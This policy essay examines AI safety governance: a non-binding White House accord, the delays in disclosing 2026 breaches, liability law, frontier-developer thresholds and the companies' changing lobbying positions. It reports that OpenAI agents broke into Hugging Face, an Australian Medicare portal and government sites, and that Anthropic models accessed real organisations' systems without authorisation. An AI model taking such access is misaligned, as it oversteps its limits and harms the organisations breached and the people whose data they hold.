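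President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, examines its wording. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the safeguards, and the negotiator notes that nobody can prove such a statement false. He found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly. This reading is slightly harsh, because Republic World quotes a closing sentence in which the companies say they are committed to the controls and audits, though that sentence sets no penalty for breaking the commitment.

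According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI policy specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the signatories had not defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure either. Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise and open to public verification. The later deadlines for hiring auditors and reviewing compliance make the accord somewhat easier to check, but the public cannot judge an audit without knowing what the auditor examined.

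### How long outsiders waited to hear of breaches

The breaches of 2026 show how voluntary disclosure works. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses a report by a United Nations scientific panel to date the warning signs of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay began with a failure to recognise the problem, which a duty to report alone could not have fixed.

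OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. It had been holding this evidence without knowing it. The search supports the argument that openness by one firm encourages others, but it might have happened much later, or not at all, if OpenAI had kept quiet.

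The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents the government gave to parliament in November. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

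Staff at Services Australia saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email. The last nine passed while the Australian government had the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

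OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is a reasonable motive, since an early report may be wrong, but Kwon conceded that passing on partial information would have been better. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

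The Australian documents also give reason not to trust government too readily. An official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, and the agency classed the incident as low in impact. A reporting rule would need to set a time limit and name an office that reads its messages promptly. Australia was considering such a rule, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. Meanwhile, the company had adopted its own time limits. A ministerial staff member, citing news reports, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days when they were ready for disclosure and within 12 when they needed a minor investigation. The company still decides when an incident is ready under that scheme.

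### Making developers pay for harm

Under liability law, a court orders whoever caused an injury to compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. The developer, which knows its own systems best, chooses the precautions, so the government does not need to know which ones work. Negligence claims do not require the sale of a product, so they can also cover harm that a model causes during internal use.

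Lawsuits deter a company less when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so it treats any larger accident as if it cost only that amount. It then takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity and has little reason to buy insurance.

The effect depends on the type of liability. Suppose the $10 million precaution that is worth $50 million to society cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The precaution then saves the firm 1% of whatever it is able to pay, so the firm buys it only if it owns more than $1 billion. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. If a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes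 the firm's whole 2% risk of losing everything, so the firm buys it if it owns more than $500 million.

A firm can therefore be too poor to pay for an accident and still have reason to prevent it. The largest frontier developers are rich enough that the threat of lawsuits gives them reason to prevent many accidents. That threat would not work for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, and much of a developer's market value would probably disappear in the same disaster.

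Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a fix in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI systems. They would also award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when a limited accident came from conduct that also risked an uninsurable catastrophe. Courts usually require malicious or reckless behaviour for punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. He also proposed compulsory liability insurance.

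Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of a related accident costing $100 million. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion, which the developer would ignore because nobody could collect damages afterward. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected extra payment of $1 billion before release, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe.

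The calculation requires a court to know the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right addition would be $1 billion, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by far more than a factor of ten. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. A $10 billion award could bankrupt a smaller developer, which brings back Shavell's problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem, but it would make liability a kind of regulation, because a legislature would have to require the insurance and decide how much cover each developer needs.

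Victims can also sue only if they know that someone has harmed them, and the Medicare case shows that they may not. One lawsuit has followed the 2026 breaches. Nautilus reports that a California legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day the White House published its accord. So far, court cases provide little evidence about whether the threat of damages makes frontier developers more careful.

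### Soft standards

Soft law consists of expectations that government does not directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and certification schemes. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, discusses Musk's comparison of AI with drugs, aircraft and cars in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that AI changes too quickly, and touches too many industries and agencies, for conventional regulation to keep up. A professional body can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature, and companies in many countries can follow it at once. Several approaches can also run side by side until one proves better.

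Marchant accepts that a company can ignore soft law, and looks for indirect ways to enforce it. Insurers can demand compliance, customers can write a standard into their contracts, and consumer-protection agencies can act against a firm that misleads the public about its practices. Such an agency can prosecute a company for falsely claiming that an auditor has checked its model, but could do little about one that says only that it believes audits are desirable.

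Anthropic's policy is good evidence for part of Marchant's case. Other developers copied it, and by Anthropic's account its principles helped inform laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But the policy also shows a drawback of flexibility, since Anthropic could remove the pledge to pause as easily as it had made it. Legislators can repeal a law too, but only in public and by winning a vote. It is similarly unclear who could stop a participant from leaving a private review scheme, such as the review by rival firms that Musk proposed in 2026.

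### A start without a statute

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes a first step that each developer could take alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company that builds or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision and can act on a disagreement, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

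Under one proposal, a developer would record who made each important decision and who objected beforehand, and publish a summary. An independent team inside the company could halt listed actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The developer would also publish how long it took to build each new system, how long outsiders took to check it, and a rule for what outsiders must finish checking before the next step.

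Several developers have already promised to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows what the promise lacks, because a bank must pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can respond with increasing severity and ultimately intervene. They propose paying the evaluators from a fund to which all participating developers contribute, and writing the power to halt into a contract. They note that bank supervision also began privately, when New York's clearing house examined its own members and expelled those that failed, before statute took over.

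Publication should do a developer little harm, because it reveals how the company makes decisions and not what its models can do. It also does not require anyone to slow down, which makes the proposal easier to adopt but leaves the race between developers as it was. The authors support their approach with 50 older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, and find that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Since they selected mechanisms that survived, the list cannot show how many such rules failed. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

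They acknowledge that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing the loss of years of work to a halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They therefore suggest that the power to halt take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. They expect lasting oversight of the most powerful systems to need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions, and see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write the statute. Once an open-weight model is published, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Even inside a company, a named person cannot stop a system that acts faster than people can respond, so the whole arrangement depends on technical means of containment and shutdown, which they assume but do not supply.

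## Which developers should be covered, and should they include the firms that ask for rules?

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao argued in MIT Technology Review that competition and the need for money had eroded the founding ideals of openness and collaboration at OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk had helped to found in 2015. Musk replied on Twitter that OpenAI should "be more open" and that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020), someone asked whether he meant regulation by national governments or by a global organisation such as the United Nations, and he answered "both".

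Musk was commenting on a company he had left. OpenAI had said he was leaving its board to avoid a conflict of interest with his work at Tesla, and he later said he had also disagreed with some of its plans. A call to regulate OpenAI alone would have looked like an attack on a former partner, and including Tesla made the principle general. He did not define "advanced", though, and a law would have to. Any test will cover some firms and not others, and the current American tests probably don't cover Tesla.

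### Why a company might want rules that bind it

In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm's expected gain from a rule depends on how likely the rule is to bind its rival. With the same illustrative payoffs, a firm gets 2 in an unregulated race, 3 if the rule binds both firms and 1 if it binds only itself. Suppose the rule is certain to bind the firm and binds the rival with probability *p*. The firm's expected payoff is then 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is more than the 2 it gets without the rule only if *p* is above one half.

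A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill because it expects competitors to escape it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made a version of this argument in a submission to the White House science office, writing that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones (Lehane, 2025). A company that simply dislikes a bill can make the same argument, which makes it hard for legislators to tell whether the objection is sincere.

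Some of the reasons firms ask for rules have nothing to do with racing. One national law is cheaper to follow than many state laws, and Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states in the first months of 2025. Rules may also help sales. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it.

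A law can also protect a company from the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the request of the Commerce Department. A rule that is expensive to follow can also hurt small competitors more than large ones, which is the basis for the charge of regulatory capture.

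### Measuring who is at the frontier

American lawmakers have mostly combined a test of the model with a test of the company. The table lists the main examples. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Large" if revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year |
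| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer (bill, 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
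| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

Under California law, any firm that starts to train a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, but most duties apply only to large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The New York figures come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act has no revenue test, and developers can contest the presumption.

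Anthropic set out its figures in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). A company spokesperson said the October draft bill represents the framework's proposals, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the figures only to the framework, so the draft may contain different ones.

Officials can apply a test based on training compute before a model exists, because a developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days, or 12 days to reach 10²⁵, so few organisations would reach either figure by accident.

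The state laws also apply early in a model's development. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins the training run, so a firm that only uses its model internally still counts. The Illinois computing total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers the objection that most improvement no longer comes from pre-training. It does not include the computing that a finished model uses to work through a problem.

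A fixed computing line misses models that reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, something that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and the Illinois definition does not mention the large model's computing in that case. The definition might also cover a start-up that downloads an open-weight model and adjusts it slightly. If the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the start-up could arguably become a frontier developer after a few days' work, because the definition counts the original training as well as later changes, though its low revenue would exempt it from most of the duties.

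Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and recommends that an agency review the criteria every year. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, but the official can only raise them. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a computing threshold, because they let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model. Under the bill, only Congress could lower the thresholds.

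A revenue threshold is easy for a regulator to check, and it exempts firms that could not afford to comply. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a developer's size, it takes 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 20% from one that earns $50 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Investors will fund large training runs long before a company has customers, so a new laboratory can build a frontier model while earning less than $500 million.

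The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to cover laboratories that spend heavily on research but earn little, without burdening start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" by tying coverage to large investments in research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A laboratory that had spent $500 million a year for three years and earned $60 million in all would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. Its annual spending would also be too low for Anthropic's framework to cover it.

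If the same laboratory had earned $40 million, the FRONTIER Act would not treat it as large either, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A company with no product would fall outside that tier however much it spent. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet only one of its two financial tests, so it would cover such a company once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. Legislators could close the gap in the FRONTIER Act by changing "and" to "or" between its two tests.

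Spending is also harder to audit than revenue, since a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips belong to AI development. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the total. A firm just below the threshold would therefore move closer to being regulated if it tested its models more, although the effect must be small for a company spending hundreds of millions.

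A law could cover developers according to what their models can do, which is the criterion closest to the danger that the rules address. OpenAI favours this approach, and Lehane asked for "capability-based" regulation in September 2026. But a developer learns what its model can do only after training it, and even then test results are incomplete evidence. Somebody would also have to test the models of companies that the law does not yet cover to find out whether it should cover them.

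A legislature can reduce this problem by using computing or spending to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide what else they must do. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already work roughly this way, since they require large developers to assess whether their models have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. But they all let the developer set the level of capability that counts as dangerous. Lehane's request mixed capability with company size, since he wanted obligations proportionate to capabilities but only for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

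### Would the rules cover Tesla?

Tesla trains AI models to drive its cars, but it would probably not be a frontier developer under Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, even though training those models could one day take more than 10²⁶ operations. Tesla's car sales are far above every revenue threshold, but both measures apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Tesla's driving models are built for a single task, turning camera images into steering and braking.

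This would change if a car maker trained a general-purpose model, such as an assistant for its drivers that could also write software, and passed the computing threshold. In Illinois it would immediately become a large developer, because the law counts all of its revenue, including revenue from cars. The FRONTIER Act's spending test refers to artificial intelligence in general, so money spent on driving software would count towards the $1 billion. A model that controlled humanoid robots in many kinds of work would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide how wide a range of tasks makes a model general-purpose.

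Anthropic's framework is broader on this point. Its two criteria do not mention foundation models, so read literally they would cover a car maker that trained a driving network with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This may be unintended, since the framework presents the criteria as a way to identify models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and a driving network is unlikely to contribute to biological weapons or computer attacks.

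Driving software excluded from these laws is still regulated, because car-safety law applies to the vehicle. Whether the exclusion is sensible therefore depends on whether the concern is crashes or a system that escapes human control, and Musk's phrase covered both.

The new laws affect Musk through xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. All the enacted state laws count the revenue of parent and sister companies, so a developer cannot avoid the large-developer category by operating through a small subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act defines affiliates more narrowly, as companies connected through an intermediary, and read literally it might leave out a parent that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company near the revenue threshold would have a reason to exploit it.

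Companies that train the most capable models should be covered whether they ask for regulation or oppose it. The American definitions do not depend on what a company has said, but companies do lobby legislators about where those definitions draw the line.

### What the leaders asked for and what their companies did

| Date | Who | Position on regulation | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman | A government framework to observe progress | Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others later that year |
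| 2017 | Musk | A public body to study the industry, then rules | No US law on AI developers existed for Tesla to support or oppose |
| February 2020 | Musk | Regulation of all developers of advanced AI, at national and global level | Musk founded a further developer, xAI, in 2023 |
| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | A licensing agency, and an international inspectorate | OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer |
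| August 2024 | Musk | California should "probably" pass SB 1047 | xAI had just opened a large computing cluster |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Federal rules in place of state ones | Opposed SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047's benefits probably exceed its costs | Obtained amendments, but did not formally endorse the bill |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership | Asked for relief from state rules on frontier models |
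| 2025 | Anthropic | Transparency rules for frontier developers | Supported SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Binding duties and outside evaluation | Published its framework |
| July 2026 | Musk | Rival laboratories review one another's models | xAI remained outside the industry's Frontier Model Forum |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules | Endorsed four California bills |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | A draft federal bill | Circulated it privately, then agreed to rewrite part of it |

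#### Musk

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down and accept liability for certain harms. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Musk called his support "a tough call" and that his company xAI would probably have been subject to the bill. Musk wrote that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

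In July 2026 Musk proposed a much weaker system, in which leading developers would talk every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two of early access to new models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Government would act only if a reviewer found a problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk argued that officials who do not work at the frontier would find it hard to judge whether a model was fit for release. He made these remarks in an interview recorded before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

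In 2017 he wanted a public body to learn what developers were doing, but in 2026 he wanted competitors to learn it because officials lacked expertise. Many governments do lack it, but that is also an argument for the public body he had once proposed. He called the meetings the "most immediate" step available, so he may have meant them as a stopgap.

Competitors understand the technology and have a reason to find faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate them to delay a rival, or to overlook them, hoping for a gentle review in return. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats, but they do not show one another unreleased models.

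#### Altman and OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Six days later he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the most powerful projects to eventually need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. They suggested that companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and that individual countries could then make those parts law. They opposed licences and audits for models below a "significant capability threshold", and thought that the systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

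In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote a letter opposing SB 1047 on the company's behalf and arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the federal government for a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example. If OpenAI had obtained everything it asked for, those companies would have faced no binding frontier-safety rule from the states or from Washington.

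OpenAI could reply that it never asked for licensing of current models, because its 2023 proposal concerned future systems far more powerful than those of 2025. This is a reasonable defence of its position on licensing, but it does not explain why the company sought to remove state rules without proposing any federal duties to replace them. Other companies were moving in the same direction. Axios (2025) described a shift in the industry's message from "begging for regulation" to confidence about the policies needed for growth and for beating China.

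OpenAI changed course again in 2026. With Congress deadlocked, it began lobbying states to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, said he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the Illinois law, which requires audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

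On 9 September Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to legislate before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of the bills.

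The four bills OpenAI endorsed had already passed the legislature, so its endorsements could have had little effect on the content of the laws. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), Newsom had signed two of them the day before OpenAI's announcement. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI had pushed to toughen a California law it first opposed. The outcome in Congress was still open, and Lehane expected to support legislation there that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not endorse a bill by name.

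#### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, a more favourable view than OpenAI's but not an endorsement. The following year Anthropic supported SB 53, which industry groups opposed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. By then, amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and allowed developers to keep risk assessments of internal models from the public.

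In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asked for more than California had enacted. It wanted independent evaluators to publish their reviews, and it wanted government to have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. It also argued that Congress should leave state laws in place unless it passed a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". This made Anthropic's own proposals the standard for replacing state law, although some of them are weaker than laws already passed. For example, the framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours.

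Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts, it would let the government block a model only to prevent foreseeable, imminent harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The harm would also have to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, so the main dispute is about the other conditions.

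Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, argued that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it much harder to block a model. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed auditors to compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock was more favourable overall, however. According to CNA, he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though he still ranked it below the FRONTIER Act.

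Where the June framework offered a choice, the draft took milder options. It does not plainly contradict the framework, which listed enforcement through the courts as one option and recommended only that governments explore licences for evaluators. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc reports no promise to change the parts on evaluators or on blocking models.

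### Reading motives from the record

Altman's and Musk's companies have changed their positions, and general calls for regulation have not reliably predicted how a company will respond to a particular bill. OpenAI went from proposing licences to opposing a state safety bill within 15 months. Anthropic has more consistently supported frontier rules, though often in versions that legislators had softened or that it had written itself.

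The companies' reasons for changing are much harder to establish, because several explanations fit the same dates. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's models became more capable and broke into outside systems, and public alarm increased. Lehane attributes the change to the new capabilities. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House argue the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. A company would have asked for federal rules that September whether it was worried about an accident or about its reputation.

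A company's support for a rule that would burden it is better evidence of sincerity, but even then its motives are hard to judge. Musk backed SB 1047 although it would probably have bound xAI. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, and xAI had started years later than its main competitors, so a law that slowed every leading developer might have helped xAI catch up. His support could have come from fear of AI, rivalry or both. Anthropic, unlike much of its industry, supported SB 53, but it already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, so it had to change less than a competitor that had none.

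Public statements leave out most lobbying. Anthropic's leaked draft is unusually informative because the company wrote it for legislators, not the public. The proposals Anthropic was prepared to make in private were weaker than its critics wanted but stronger than anything OpenAI had asked of Congress in 2025. The draft does not show whether Anthropic preferred the milder options or chose them because it guessed a divided Congress would pass them.

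## What do industry opponents of regulation object?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for some binding rules while other parts of the industry worked to prevent them. The opponents include the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI companies, and trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The White House has largely taken their side since January 2025. President Trump wrote in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The opponents' main objections concern cost, competition with China, conflicting state laws, officials' lack of expertise and the power of large firms.

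### Cost and delay

Complying with a rule takes staff and money that a company could put into its product. Some rules also make the company wait, which can cost it far more than the paperwork.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or 5% to 9% of its price. The estimate covers products such as software that screens job applicants and predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models, so it is of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs.

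A frontier developer spends so much that even a large compliance team would be a small part of its budget. Suppose it employs 50 compliance staff at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. Over 36 months that comes to $60 million, which is 6% of the $1 billion a developer must have spent to count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, and 0.6% of the $10 billion for a "very large" one.

If a model would earn $5 billion in the year before a better one replaced it, a 30-day wait for approval would cost its developer about $400 million, or 20 times the yearly cost of the compliance team. The developer would lose less if every rival had to wait too, because customers could not go elsewhere, but they would still go without the model's benefits during the wait. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against licensing than against incident reporting or published safety plans. The state laws in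 California, New York and Illinois do not make developers wait for a regulator's approval.

CCIA's estimate is far larger. According to Broadband Breakfast, its chief economist calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he assumes businesses would adopt AI faster. If the government collects roughly 17 cents of every extra dollar of output, the economy would have to produce more than $3 trillion extra in a decade. That is a very large effect to attribute to state laws, many of which have nothing to do with frontier developers. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

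A government can reduce compliance costs by stating the goal of a rule and letting each firm choose how to meet it. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator of this kind for the most advanced AI development in Britain. But a firm may not know whether it has done enough to satisfy a broad principle, and may spend heavily on lawyers to find out.

### Competition with China

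In a 2023 essay, Andreessen warned that China might come to dominate AI globally, and argued that American companies should build the technology as fast as they can. Leading the Future, a political group he funds, makes a similar case. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, wants a national framework that helps the United States win the race against China "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

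The argument has the same logic as the two-firm race, in which a rule that binds only one firm leaves that firm worse off than no rule would. However well Congress drafts a law, it cannot regulate a laboratory in Beijing that does no business in the United States.

The damage depends on how long a rule delays American developers, compared with how far ahead they are. A duty to report incidents or publish a safety plan need not delay a training run. But the common speed limit in Gan's economic model lengthened the period before superhuman AI from 18 months to 69. With that delay, American developers would lose a lead of one or two years unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The China objection is therefore strong against a unilateral speed limit but weak against most of the rules that American states have adopted.

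Some rules could even protect the lead. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of months of training without paying for it. Of the promises in Wang and colleagues' study, companies showed the least evidence of keeping the one to protect weights. A binding security standard would take some engineers away from other work, but it would make the finished model harder for a foreign government to obtain.

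The administration's policy on chips is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Lau and colleagues report that it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals do not refute the objection, since a government that is wrong about chips can still be right about safety rules. But computing power is a major input to frontier training, so anyone who puts the lead over China first has more reason to oppose those sales than a duty to report accidents.

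Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company publicly releases generative AI that could shape opinion. The purpose is largely political control, so the rules don't guarantee safety, but they show that a government can require checks before release and still compete. Laws like the EU's, which impose duties on companies that sell in a market, also cover foreign firms that sell there, but not models that a foreign state keeps for its own use.

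### A patchwork of state laws

Companies that operate across the United States object to following different rules in each state. Keith reports that at a December 2026 panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers also said that states may define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, though most did not become law.

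The proposed solution is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. According to the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones".

Different laws cause serious trouble when a company cannot obey them all at once. If one state requires an incident report within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a developer can report to both within 72 hours. If one state's safety plan must contain everything in another's and more, the developer can use the fuller plan for both. But in Schruers's example, a company would have to both collect a document and refrain from collecting it, which is impossible. Developers can mostly obey the state laws on frontier AI together, and California, New York and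 Illinois use the same threshold for training compute. Handling the differences between these laws takes lawyers' time, which matters less to a firm with more than $500 million in revenue than to a small one.

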